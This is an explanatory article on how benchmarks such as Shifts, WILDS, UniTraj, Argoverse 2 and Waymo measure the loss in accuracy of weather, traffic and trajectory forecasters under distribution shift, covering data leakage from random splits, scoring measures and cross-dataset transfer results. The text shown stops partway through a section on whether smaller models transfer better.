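# Benchmarks that test forecasting models under distribution shift

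## What is distribution shift in forecasting, and why can an ordinary test miss it?

A forecasting model uses a record of the past to estimate what comes next, such as tomorrow's temperature at a weather station, the number of cars that will pass a road sensor in the next hour, or a cyclist's path over the next few seconds. To build and test a machine-learning forecaster, developers set aside part of the record, fit the model to the rest, and report its error on the part they set aside. This procedure assumes that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) points out that this assumption seldom holds once a model is in use. Roads, seasons, sensors and habits differ between where and when the data were recorded and where and when the model is used.

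Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. A distribution-shift benchmark is a dataset with some condition, such as a city or a year, kept out of training so that researchers can measure how much worse the forecasts become under that condition.

### Two ways the data can change

Here, $x$ is the context a forecaster receives and $y$ is the future it has to predict. For time series, *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) defines the task as pairs of windows, where $x$ is the last $L$ steps of the series (the look-back) and $y$ is the next $H$ steps (the horizon). In trajectory prediction, which forecasts the positions of road users, $x$ comes from a scenario, a recorded traffic scene lasting several seconds that includes the road users' tracks and usually a map. For example, in the driving dataset *Argoverse 2*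 (2023), the model receives five seconds of movement and has to predict the next six, at ten positions per second.

What the model learns is an estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each future given the context. The distribution of whole examples has two factors,

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x),$$

and shift means that $p_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$. Either factor can be responsible.

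Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a model might be trained in a city with hardly any roundabouts and then used in a city full of them. Drivers handle roundabouts the same way in both cities, but the model has been trained on few examples. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. When a car approaches an occupied zebra crossing at 40 km/h, most drivers in the training city might brake, while most in the new city drive on. The same context now has a different likely future, so more data from the first city would not help. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists seasons and recalibrated sensors among the causes of covariate shift, and outside interventions and regime changes among the causes of concept shift. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization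 via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) describes concept shift as the less explored of the two in forecasting.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the developers put into $x$. If $x$ omits the road surface, the first snowfall looks like concept shift, since a car at the same speed and distance now takes longer to stop. If $x$ includes the road surface, the same snowfall is covariate shift. A held-out city usually brings both kinds at once, and a rise in error there does not show how much each contributed. Some papers, including *Drift Happens* (2026), also use the term label shift for a change in $p(y)$. In forecasting, label shift rarely occurs alone, because today's $y$ is part of tomorrow's $x$.

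A forecasting model in use always faces some shift, because it forecasts times later than its training data. A gap of a week may hardly matter, but one that spans a new motorway, a pandemic or a change in the speed limit may matter a great deal. Benchmarks therefore test models on data from a later month or year. They also vary the place (another city or country), the weather (snow when the model has seen only clear days), driving behaviour (more aggressive or more cautious) and the kind of scenario (roundabouts or merges that the designers removed from the training data).

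### What a random split lets through

The split is the rule that assigns each example to training, validation or test. A random split works well when the examples are independent of one another, but forecasting examples mostly are not.

If a long series is cut into windows of length $L$, each starting $s$ steps after the one before, consecutive windows share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their values. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives an example with $L=700$ and $s=1$, where the overlap is 99.86%, so a random split puts a near-copy of most test windows into the training set. The paper is about classifiers of sensor signals, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasting. In its experiments, widening the step from 2 to 100, with the other settings equal, lowered the classifiers' precision under a random split by a median of 0.256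 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that drop comes from the smaller training set that wider steps leave, and the figure is based on only 14 pairs of runs.

In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured the effect on forecasts directly by training a small recurrent neural network on 1,462 daily temperatures. They cut the series into windows either before or after dividing it into training and test sets. In tenfold cross-validation, where each tenth of the series serves once as the test, cutting the windows first made the root-mean-square error look up to 20.5% lower (2.30 instead of 2.89). With a single chronological division, the distortion was typically below 5%, which makes sense because only windows at the one or two borders between sets can then contain data from both sides. The study used one short series and one kind of network, so it is weak evidence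 for the size of the effect elsewhere.

Even a chronological split can leak information from the test period into training. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that this can happen when a series is smoothed or normalised before it is split, or when one model learns from many series. If the series do not line up in calendar time, the training part of one may overlap with the test period of another. A model could then train on one motorway sensor's record of a traffic jam and be tested on the same jam at another sensor.

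Driving data have the same problem in space. *Argoverse 2* holds 250,000 scenarios from six American cities in a random 80/10/10 split. The scenarios do not overlap in time, but a random split can put training and test scenes on the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this overlap in two datasets used for online mapping, which is drawing a local road map from camera and lidar data. In nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, about 85% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In the sensor recordings of *Argoverse 2*, which are separate from its forecasting scenarios, the figure was about 42%. On splits where the training and test locations did not overlap, some mapping methods lost more than 45 points of average precision out of 100.

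The most careful measurement comes from planning, where a model chooses the car's own path from its sensors. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of test scenes in the NAVSIM benchmark lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They redrew the split by region, which cut the overlap to 0.2%, then trained the same planners on each split and scored both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. With the new split, the three planners that use sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points out of 100, while a baseline with no sensors, which cannot recognise a street, lost 1.5. For the planner with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. That pattern is hard to explain unless the planner had memorised some places.

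Löwens and colleagues, however, had earlier removed Pittsburgh from the training data of one of these planners and found no drop on a test that includes re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal on the original recordings and found a loss of about 11 points in Pittsburgh, but they tested two other planners, so the disagreement remains partly unresolved. The figures also may not carry over to trajectory prediction. A trajectory predictor usually receives the map as an input, so it gains less from memorizing the road layout, although it could still learn how drivers behave at a particular junction.

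A held-out split fixes this by assigning whole streets, cities, sensors or periods to either the training set or the test set. Benchmark designers choose how far apart the two sets are. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* offers a "near" split, which uses separate areas of the same cities, and a "far" split, which uses separate cities. A good score on the near split is not evidence that a model will work in a new city.

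### How forecasts are scored

For a single series, the plainest measure is the mean absolute error over the horizon:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} |\hat y_t - y_t|.$$

MAE carries the units of the series, so nobody can average it over temperatures and car counts. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides it by the error that a naive forecast makes on the training part of the same series, of length $T$. The naive forecast repeats the value from $m$ steps earlier, for example from the same hour of the previous day:

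$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-m}|}.$$

A MASE below 1 means the model's error is smaller than the naive forecast's error in training. Because the denominator comes from the training period, MASE also rises when the test period is more volatile.

Many forecasters output a whole distribution, with cumulative distribution function $F$. The continuous ranked probability score compares it with the value $y$ that occurred:

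$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz.$$

It is low when the forecast distribution is narrow and close to the observed value, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error.

In trajectory prediction the error is a distance in metres between predicted positions $\hat s_t$ and true positions $s_t$. The average displacement error (ADE) is its mean over all steps and the final displacement error (FDE) is its value at the last step. Because a car at a junction may go left or right, models usually offer $K$ paths, typically six, and the standard measures count only the best one:

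$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert \hat s_t^{(k)} - s_t\rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k}\lVert \hat s_H^{(k)} - s_H\rVert.$$

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the $K$ endpoints comes close enough to the true one. As Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, explain, "close enough" means within 2 metres in *Argoverse 2*, while the Waymo Open Motion Dataset uses a rectangle whose size depends on the road user's speed, so miss rates from the two are not comparable. Brier-FDE, in full brier-minFDE, adds a penalty for low confidence in the best path:

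$$\text{brier-minFDE}_K = \text{minFDE}_K + (1-\pi)^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to that path. With an endpoint 1.4 metres off, the score is 1.44 if $\pi$ was 0.8 and 2.04 if it was 0.2.

*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports the average error over 20 predicted paths instead of the minimum. Its reasons are that there is no way to tell on the road which prediction will turn out best, and that the minimum overrates models that occasionally produce a lucky path. Knoche and colleagues add that bunching six paths around the most likely outcome lowers minFDE, while spreading them out lowers the miss rate. The ranking of models under shift can therefore depend on the measure.

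### Degradation and error are separate questions

Degradation is the relative rise in error from in-distribution test data, drawn from the training conditions, to shifted test data, drawn from the conditions held out:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{E_{\text{shifted}} - E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}}.$$

Some papers, such as *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), report the plain difference in metres. A hypothetical example shows what can and cannot be concluded from these numbers. Forecaster A has learned how traffic usually moves at particular junctions, while forecaster B relies on lane geometry and speed.

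| Invented figures: minFDE | Random split | Held-out city | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1.00 m | 1.80 m | 80% |
| Forecaster B | 1.20 m | 1.50 m | 25% |

A has the lower error on the random split, so a developer who ran only that test would choose it, even though B has the lower error in the new city. B also has the lower degradation, but low degradation doesn't always go with low error. A crude rule that assumes each car keeps its present speed and heading might miss by 4 metres on both tests, which would give it zero degradation but the largest error of the three on each. Anyone choosing a model for the new city needs to know its error there. Degradation shows how far the score on familiar data can serve as a guide to that error. Because degradation is a ratio, the same extra 0.3 metres raises it more for a model whose original error was smaller.

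Even the 80% rise in error may not be due entirely to the shift, because the new city may be harder to forecast. If its traffic is faster, errors in metres grow for every forecaster, including one trained there. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with photographs of wheat fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the ears harder to pick out whatever the training data. The paper recommends keeping the test data fixed and changing only the training data. Suppose A is retrained with some scenes from the new city in place of old ones, and its error there is 1.40 metres. Then half of its original 0.80-metre rise comes from the difficulty of the city and half from never having seen it.

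This happened with the NAVSIM planners. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own test set, as is done for a leaderboard, two of the planners appeared to lose 2.1 and 0.3 points under the regional split, and the baseline without sensors appeared to gain 2.3. On shared scenes, the two planners lost 6.1 and 3.8 points. The difference in difficulty between the test sets had hidden most of these losses. But the comparison on shared scenes needs training data from the shifted condition, which often doesn't exist, so many benchmarks use the simpler comparison between separate test sets.

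### The general benchmarks that came first

Much of the earlier testing for shift relied on artificial changes, such as noise added to photographs or recoloured handwritten digits. Koh and colleagues argued that robustness to these changes may not carry over to natural shifts, and assembled ten datasets to test the latter. Each dataset is a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or countries. The test measures performance either on domains absent from training or on the worst-performing domain among those included in it. Accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue images fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at a hospital outside the training set, and the score for naming animals in photographs fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on new cameras. These results show that natural shifts can seriously reduce performance, but not how often they do, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out others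 where the shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects from a car in different locations.

Most of the ten tasks involve classifying images or text; the others include predicting the properties of molecules and completing program code. In one task, models are trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, but they only have to identify what is in each image, not predict what will be there later. None of the ten involves predicting future values of a measured quantity. Malinin and colleagues noted the emphasis on images and included weather and vehicle motion in the Shifts dataset, which they released in 2021.

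## What does a large dataset with built-in shift contribute?

The two forecasting tasks in Shifts are to predict where vehicles will drive over the next five seconds and to predict the temperature or type of weather at a given place and time. Shifts also includes a task on translation from English into Russian. The technology company Yandex supplied the weather and driving data from its own services, and its researchers built the dataset with groups at Oxford and Cambridge. Malinin and colleagues decided in advance which places, climates and months to leave out of the training data, and gave every later user the same split.

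### What the vehicle data contain

The vehicle part has 600,000 scenes of ten seconds each, or 1,667 hours. A model receives the first five seconds and forecasts the last five, at five positions per second. The scenes come from six places: Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Tel Aviv and Modiin in Israel, and Ann Arbor in the United States. Every scene has tags for place, season, time of day (daylight, twilight or night) and precipitation (none, rain, sleet or snow). However, Moscow supplies 85% of the scenes, and 87% of all scenes are dry. The recordings span only eight months, so they include no spring scenes and cannot be used to measure how a forecaster's accuracy changes over several years.

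A model receives data on the movement of vehicles and pedestrians, along with a detailed map showing lanes, speed limits, crossings and the state of the traffic lights. It forecasts the movement of vehicles visible when the forecast begins. The baseline tests count only vehicles whose whole future path the sensors recorded, so they exclude a car that disappears behind a lorry after two seconds.

Each vehicle also has tags for its manoeuvre, so a researcher can look at turns or sudden stops separately. In the evaluation portion, 433,576 vehicles have the tag "stationary" and 413,920 "move forward", while only 56,453 have a tag for moving left or right. An average error over all vehicles gives little information about turns because so few vehicles make them. A forecaster can also get a parked car right by predicting that it will stay where it is, so a city with many parked cars could have a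 low average error for that reason alone.

The scenes are also not a representative sample of driving. Malinin and colleagues drew them from a much larger collection, favouring scenes in which the fleet's own predictor had made mistakes and taking extra scenes from places where the fleet drove less often. Hard scenes make a test more informative, but the average error on Shifts does not estimate the error in everyday traffic. The selection could widen or narrow the gap between cities if the fleet's predictor failed for different reasons in each.

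The "true" paths are estimates made by the cars' software, which detected other road users with lidar, radar and cameras and linked the detections into tracks. The team removed scenes with a known system failure and scenes with physically impossible movement, such as two cars passing through each other. Smaller tracking errors may remain, and if snow or rain makes them more common, some of the apparent forecasting error in bad weather is measurement error.

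### Who trains where

The standard partition gives each condition a fixed role. Developers fit a model to the training data, compare versions of it on the development data, and use the evaluation data for the final test.

| Part | Places | Precipitation | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | None | 388,406 |
| Development, in-distribution | Moscow | None | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis | None, rain, snow | 9,569 |
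| Evaluation, in-distribution | Moscow | None | 26,865 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | None, rain, sleet, snow | 9,939 |

Putting different cities into the two shifted sets guards against the common mistake of testing a model on the same places used to tune it. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it works in Innopolis has, in effect, used Innopolis for training, but can still use Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor to test how the model performs in an unseen place.

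Malinin and colleagues intended the condition tags for analysing results, not for building models. They wanted to imitate a company that sends its cars somewhere new without knowing in advance what will be different. This makes the task harder than in WILDS, where a method may use the domain label of each training example. Season and time of day also have tags, but the partition does not hold out any value of either, so a Moscow training scene can be from a summer afternoon or a winter night.

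The standard partition leaves out about 138,000 scenes, nearly a quarter of the dataset. Subtracting the published counts shows that these include about 69,000 Moscow scenes with rain, sleet or snow and more than 34,000 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The team released software for dividing the data in other ways, and the unused scenes matter for working out why forecasts get worse.

### How much worse the forecasts become

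The baseline forecasters are ensembles, groups of networks with the same design that start training from different random values. To forecast one vehicle, each network proposes several paths. Every network then estimates the probability of every proposed path, including those from the other networks. The method averages each path's estimates on a logarithmic scale, keeps the five paths with the highest averages, and converts the averages into confidences that add up to 1.

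Malinin and colleagues tried two designs. The behavioural-cloning network is a simple recurrent network trained to imitate the recorded movements. The deep imitative model learns a transformation from random noise to paths, so it can calculate the exact probability of any path. Both receive a picture of the area around the vehicle, 128 metres on each side, with separate layers for the map and the road users. The picture shows the road users only at the last observed moment, so these baselines make little use of the five seconds of history.

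Because minADE ignores all but the closest of the five paths, the team also reported a weighted ADE,

$$\text{weightedADE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\text{ADE}_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the confidence in path $k$. For groups of five networks on the evaluation data, the errors were as follows (the degradation is calculated from them).

| Measure | Moscow, dry | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
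| Behavioural cloning, minADE | 0.777 m | 1.014 m | 31% |
| Behavioural cloning, minFDE | 1.636 m | 2.278 m | 39% |
| Behavioural cloning, weighted ADE | 1.028 m | 1.299 m | 26% |
| Deep imitative model, minADE | 0.728 m | 0.918 m | 26% |
| Deep imitative model, minFDE | 1.493 m | 2.000 m | 34% |
| Deep imitative model, weighted ADE | 1.424 m | 1.754 m | 23% |

The errors rose for both designs on every measure, but which design looks better depends on the measure. The deep imitative model has lower minADE and minFDE but higher weighted ADE, both in Moscow and in the new cities. Malinin and colleagues suggest that its paths are more varied. Varied paths make it more likely that one of the five is close to the car's actual path, but they add unnecessary alternatives when the car is clearly going straight.

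But weighted ADE also has a flaw. Suppose a car at a T-junction is equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right. A model that gives each outcome half its confidence has errors of 0 and 20 metres, so its weighted error is 10 metres. A model that always predicts the midpoint has the same error, even though no car ends up there. The team proved that a model can always minimise its expected weighted ADE by repeating a single compromise path.

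They proposed another measure to avoid this, the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL). For one vehicle it is

$$\text{cNLL} = -\ln\!\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{H}\mathcal{N}\big(s_t;\,\hat s_t^{(k)},\,I\big)\right] - H\ln 2\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre in each direction, centred on the predicted position. The last term makes the lowest possible value zero. If only the endpoint counts, the two-path model in the T-junction example scores about 0.7 and the midpoint model scores 50, so cNLL strongly favours the model that keeps both outcomes.

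On cNLL, the behavioural-cloning ensemble went from 57.75 in Moscow to 95.00 in the new cities, a degradation of 65%. The same forecasts degraded by 26% on weighted ADE. The cNLL figure is larger because cNLL grows roughly with the square of the distance, which gives large misses much more weight. A figure such as "30% worse in a new city" therefore means little unless the measure is named.

The loss under shift also depends on the city. On the shifted development data, the same ensemble's minADE rose from 0.765 to 0.887 metres, or 16%, about half the rise in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The rise may be smaller because roughly three quarters of the development scenes come from Skolkovo and Innopolis, which may resemble Moscow more closely. A developer who had used the development cities to predict the loss in the evaluation cities would have greatly underestimated it.

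Using five networks instead of one improved the forecasts but did not make them less sensitive to the shift. For behavioural cloning, the ensemble lowered minADE by about 6% in both Moscow and the new cities, so the degradation stayed at 31%. For the deep imitative model, the degradation rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, because minADE improved more in Moscow than elsewhere. The ensembles also produce uncertainty estimates.

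These are simple models from 2021, and the gap may be larger or smaller for a current predictor. The results are better evidence that the standard split produces a substantial gap than of its size for predictors in general.

### Why the gap has no single cause

A model trained on dry Moscow scenes and tested on all weather in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor faces changes in both location and precipitation. The total error does not show how much each change contributed, but the scene counts give a rough limit on the role of precipitation. The evaluation portion of the dataset has 5,726 scenes with rain, sleet or snow, of which 2,057 are from the five places other than Moscow, so at most 21% of the 9,939 shifted test scenes can have had any precipitation.

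Most of the gap between Moscow and the new cities probably comes from the location, or from something else that changes with it, rather than from precipitation. If precipitation caused the entire gap, dry scenes in the new cities would be no harder than dry scenes in Moscow. Assuming every scene had the same number of vehicles, the wet and snowy scenes would then need an average minADE of about 1.9 metres, two and a half times the Moscow figure, to bring the overall average up to 1.014, which is possible but seems unlikely.

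A researcher could take the model trained on dry Moscow scenes and test it on the 69,000 unused scenes of Moscow in rain, sleet and snow. This would show the effect of a change in precipitation without a change of city. Testing the same model on the unused dry scenes from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv would show the effect of a change of city.

A change of place still combines several causes of shift. OATML's *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* (2021), a post by the Oxford group behind the dataset, mentions that road layout, traffic laws and drivers' manners may change together between cities. It also points out that some scenes in Tel Aviv closely resemble ones in Moscow, and that a model trained in Moscow may handle rare scenes there badly, such as extremely dense traffic. The shifted test set therefore mixes familiar and unfamiliar situations, and its average error may understate how much worse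 a model does in the unfamiliar ones.

All the training data also come from Moscow, so a model cannot learn which driving habits are common everywhere and which are local. Training in several cities might teach it the difference, so the 31% is not an estimate of what a company with cars in ten cities would lose in an eleventh. The test locations are limited too, because Russia, Israel and the United States all have right-hand traffic, so the data don't test the change to driving on the left.

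Finally, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv may simply be harder to forecast than Moscow, and the only way to check is to retrain on the new conditions. The team ran such an experiment on the weather data.

### What retraining revealed about the weather task

The weather data contain about 10 million records from roughly 8,000 weather stations, covering September 2018 to September 2019. For each record, a model predicts either the air temperature two metres above the ground or one of nine classes that combine cloud cover with precipitation. Its 123 inputs come mostly from the forecasts of three numerical weather models, which simulate the atmosphere with physical equations. The learned model therefore mainly combines and corrects existing forecasts rather than working from past observations alone. Some of the rise in error under shift could come from the numerical models being less accurate in the new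 conditions.

The partition again changes two things at once, here climate and time of year. Training uses about 3.1 million records from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates between September and early April. The shifted evaluation data are 576,626 records from snow and polar climates between mid-May and early July. Even so, the shifted records are warmer on average than the training data. Malinin and colleagues suggest this is because the shifted data fall in the northern summer and most of the training data in winter.

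The main baseline is a group of ten models built from decision trees. Its root-mean-square error in predicting temperature was 1.52 °C on in-distribution evaluation data and 2.37 °C on shifted data, which is 56% higher. Its accuracy in classifying the weather fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. Part of that fall reflects a harder test, because the accuracy of a rule that always chooses the most common class also fell, from 37.9% to 30.0%. But the baseline's lead over that rule shrank from about 30 percentage points to 17.

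These temperature errors and accuracies are the same in the paper that Malinin and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and in their February 2022 revision. The macro-F1 scores, which weight all nine weather classes equally, differ between the two. They fall from 49.8 to 28.8 in the conference version and from 44.1 to 22.2 in the revision. Anyone comparing a new method with these baselines needs to check which version the numbers come from.

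The weather results also show two models' ranking reversing under shift, which is why shifted tests are necessary. On in-distribution data, a single decision-tree model had a slightly lower temperature error than a single neural network (1.60 against 1.62 °C). On shifted data, the neural network's error was clearly lower (2.40 against 2.60 °C).

To find out which change did more harm, the team kept the test data the same and extended the training data. One version added the missing climates during the original months, another added later months for the original climates, and a third added both. The results for the ten-model ensemble on the shifted evaluation data were:

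| Training data | Temperature error (RMSE) | Weather-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.37 °C | 46.7% |
| Missing climates added | 2.26 °C | 50.4% |
| Later months added | 2.16 °C | 50.2% |
| Both added | 2.04 °C | 53.0% |

Adding the missing months lowered the temperature error by 0.21 °C, compared with 0.11 °C for adding the missing climates. The difference was greater for a single model, which did not improve when the climates were added. For weather classes, the two additions helped about equally. Which shift is worse therefore depends on what the model has to predict, even when the stations and dates are the same.

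In the last row, training on both missing conditions removed only 0.33 °C of the original 0.85 °C gap between in-distribution and shifted error, or about two fifths. This improvement is unlikely to come merely from having more data, because the error on familiar development data rose slightly, from 1.51 to 1.54 °C. Much of the remaining 0.52 °C is probably there because the test conditions are harder for any model of this kind to predict.

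Malinin and colleagues describe the third version as having no shift, but it adds the new climates and the new months separately. It apparently still lacks the combination that makes up the test set, snow and polar stations in summer, so unfamiliar data could still explain some of the remaining gap. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat the 56% degradation as a measure of the harm done by shift alone.

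The difficulty of the new cities may also account for a large share of the 31% degradation for vehicles. A researcher could check this by retraining with the unused scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

### The competition in 2021

The dataset's makers ran a public competition with it from July to November 2021. Entrants started with the training and development data. In October they received the evaluation inputs, without the answers or condition tags, and could adjust their models and submit forecasts until early November. This kept data from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor out of most of the development period, although entrants got some feedback from the evaluation leaderboard in the final weeks.

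According to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, Alexei Postnikov won the vehicle track under the team name SBTeam, and Ivan Bondarenko won the weather track. First prize in each was $5,000. The translation track had no winner because no entry beat the organisers' baseline. The results page ranks the winning teams without giving scores, so the ranking alone does not show how far they improved on the baselines.

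A win also wouldn't necessarily mean that a model's performance dropped less under shift. The organisers ranked entries with retention curves, which combine the size of the errors with how well a model's uncertainty estimates identify its worst forecasts. They scored in-distribution and shifted data together, so an entrant could move up by making better forecasts in Moscow or by improving only the uncertainty estimates, without forecasting any better elsewhere. The competition continued in 2022 as an independent international collaboration.

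### How Argoverse 2 and Waymo differ

When Shifts appeared, it was the largest public dataset for predicting vehicle motion. Malinin and colleagues list 1,118 hours for the ride-hailing company Lyft's dataset, 574 for Waymo's and 320 for the first version of Argoverse. By these figures, Shifts is almost 50% larger than Lyft's dataset and nearly three times the size of Waymo's, although OATML described it as almost 50% larger than Waymo's. The later *Argoverse 2* has about 764 hours (250,000 scenarios of eleven seconds each).

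How the designers divided the data matters more here than its size. The standard splits of *Argoverse 2* and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset do not reserve a city or a type of weather for testing. Researchers can use them to find which model predicts best in the places where the cars already drive, but the splits do not provide the pair of test sets needed to calculate degradation.

Researchers can create such a pair themselves, and some have re-split the Waymo data by type of scenario. To hold out a city from *Argoverse 2*, a researcher has to remove that city's scenarios from the training set and retrain every model in the comparison, because models trained on the standard split have already seen all six cities. Two groups that hold out different cities will also get results that are hard to compare, a problem that a common partition removes. The choice of places can matter a lot, since in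 the Shifts baselines the same ensemble degraded by 16% in one group of places and by 31% in another.

*Argoverse 2* has the advantage of training data from several cities, which is closer to the situation of a company that already operates in many places and wants to enter one more. A researcher could imitate this with Shifts by training on five of its places and testing on the sixth, but Moscow would still supply most of the training scenes unless the researcher left out many of the Moscow scenes.

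## Do driving predictors work in other places and on other datasets?

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a predictor on one dataset and measure its error on another without further training. *Argoverse 2* and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset can each serve as a shifted test for models trained on the other. The new scenes usually come from other streets or cities, and a different team chose, recorded and labelled them. Shifts also tests predictors on held-out cities, but its driving data come from one company's fleet and share one format. A cross-dataset test covers more of the changes that can occur in practice, but makes it harder to tell which change caused the extra error.

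### What researchers must make equal first

Most predictors cannot process a second dataset as it stands, because its files, maps and time spans differ. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, built software that converts several driving datasets into one format and trains and scores different predictors on the result. These were some of the differences they had to remove:

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Setting in the experiments |
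|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 s | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Horizon | 6 s | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s |
| Distance between map points | about 1 m | 0.2 to 2 m | about 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Coordinates | 2D | 2D | 3D | 2D |

All three datasets provide ten positions per second. Datasets sampled at a different rate need resampling, because a network trained on how far cars move in a tenth of a second would otherwise estimate their speeds incorrectly.

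Researchers also have to drop any information that one of the datasets lacks, which seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) tested this on their L4 Motion Forecasting dataset, about 90,000 scenarios from Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California. They trained QCNet, a leading predictor, with and without extra data such as speed limits, stop lines, parking lanes and the dimensions of road users. Its minFDE was 0.68 or 0.69 metres in all six versions. They compared the versions only on data like the training data, so stop lines might still help in an unfamiliar city.

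The datasets also differ in whose predicted paths they score. *Argoverse 2* scores one road user per scenario, while Waymo scores up to eight, who can include the recording car and road users who disappear from view before the scenario ends. To match the two, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses one fully observed road user from each Waymo scenario, chosen in effect at random. It uses five seconds of history and scores the next 4.1 seconds, because Waymo's training scenarios last only 9.1 seconds.

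This kind of matching can change how hard a dataset is. Waymo's makers picked out scenes with difficult manoeuvres, and their standard task allows only about one second of history. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) suspect that with five seconds of history, some of the turning and braking becomes part of the input, which leaves an easier future to predict. In their tests, predictors trained and tested on Waymo had lower errors than those trained and tested on *Argoverse 2*, with one exception on one measure. But Waymo looked harder when Feng and colleagues used two seconds of history. They extrapolated each vehicle's motion with a Kalman filter, a simple method that uses no map. The predicted endpoint was within 10 metres of the true one for about 24% of trajectories in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in *Argoverse 2*.

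Some differences between datasets remain after any conversion. Waymo's maps divide lanes into longer segments than *Argoverse 2*'s, and its tracks contain less measurement noise.

### How to read a table of transfer errors

Let $E_{ij}$ be the error of a model trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$. Degradation compares it with $E_{ii}$, the same model's error on its home dataset. Because the second dataset may simply be harder, it also helps to compare it with the error of a model trained there:

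$$ \text{excess over local training} = \frac{E_{ij}-E_{jj}}{E_{jj}}.$$

Here the test data stay the same, as WILDS recommends, but the excess error can look small if the local model had little training data.

The UniTraj results show how much degradation and this excess can differ. This table gives the Brier-FDE of MTR, a large network that won Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022.

| MTR trained on | Training trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
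|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The model trained on Waymo has 46% higher error on nuScenes than on Waymo. Its error on nuScenes is only 8% higher than that of the model trained on nuScenes, but that model is a weak baseline because nuScenes has so few training examples. Compared with the model trained on all three datasets, the Waymo model's error on nuScenes is 37% higher.

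Feng and colleagues found the same overall pattern with two smaller predictors, Wayformer and AutoBot. Each did best on a dataset when trained on that dataset, and training on Waymo transferred best, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. To test whether Waymo's advantage came only from its size, they retrained AutoBot on 30,000 examples from each dataset, and the order stayed the same. They attribute the rest of the advantage to variety, since Waymo has roughly twice the share of turns. Size still helped, as AutoBot's Brier-FDE on nuScenes fell from 4.42 to 3.73 when it was trained on all of Waymo's data instead of 30,000 examples.

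These results from 2024 gave later studies a common procedure and showed that a high rank on one dataset is weak evidence of a high rank on another. MTR trained on all three datasets together ranked first among public methods on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time, but this result does not test performance under shift, because the training data include every dataset in the test.

### Did smaller models lose less?

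A large network has more capacity to fit the quirks of one dataset, so a smaller one might transfer better. Yao and colleagues tested this using the matched version of *Argoverse 2* and Waymo, comparing QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) with their own network (about 0.34 million).

Their network receives and predicts smooth curves instead of lists of points. A degree-5 polynomial describes a road user's five-second history with six control points instead of 50 positions, and cubic curves describe the lanes. Such a curve cannot follow every small jump in a noisy track, so the network has less noise to learn from.

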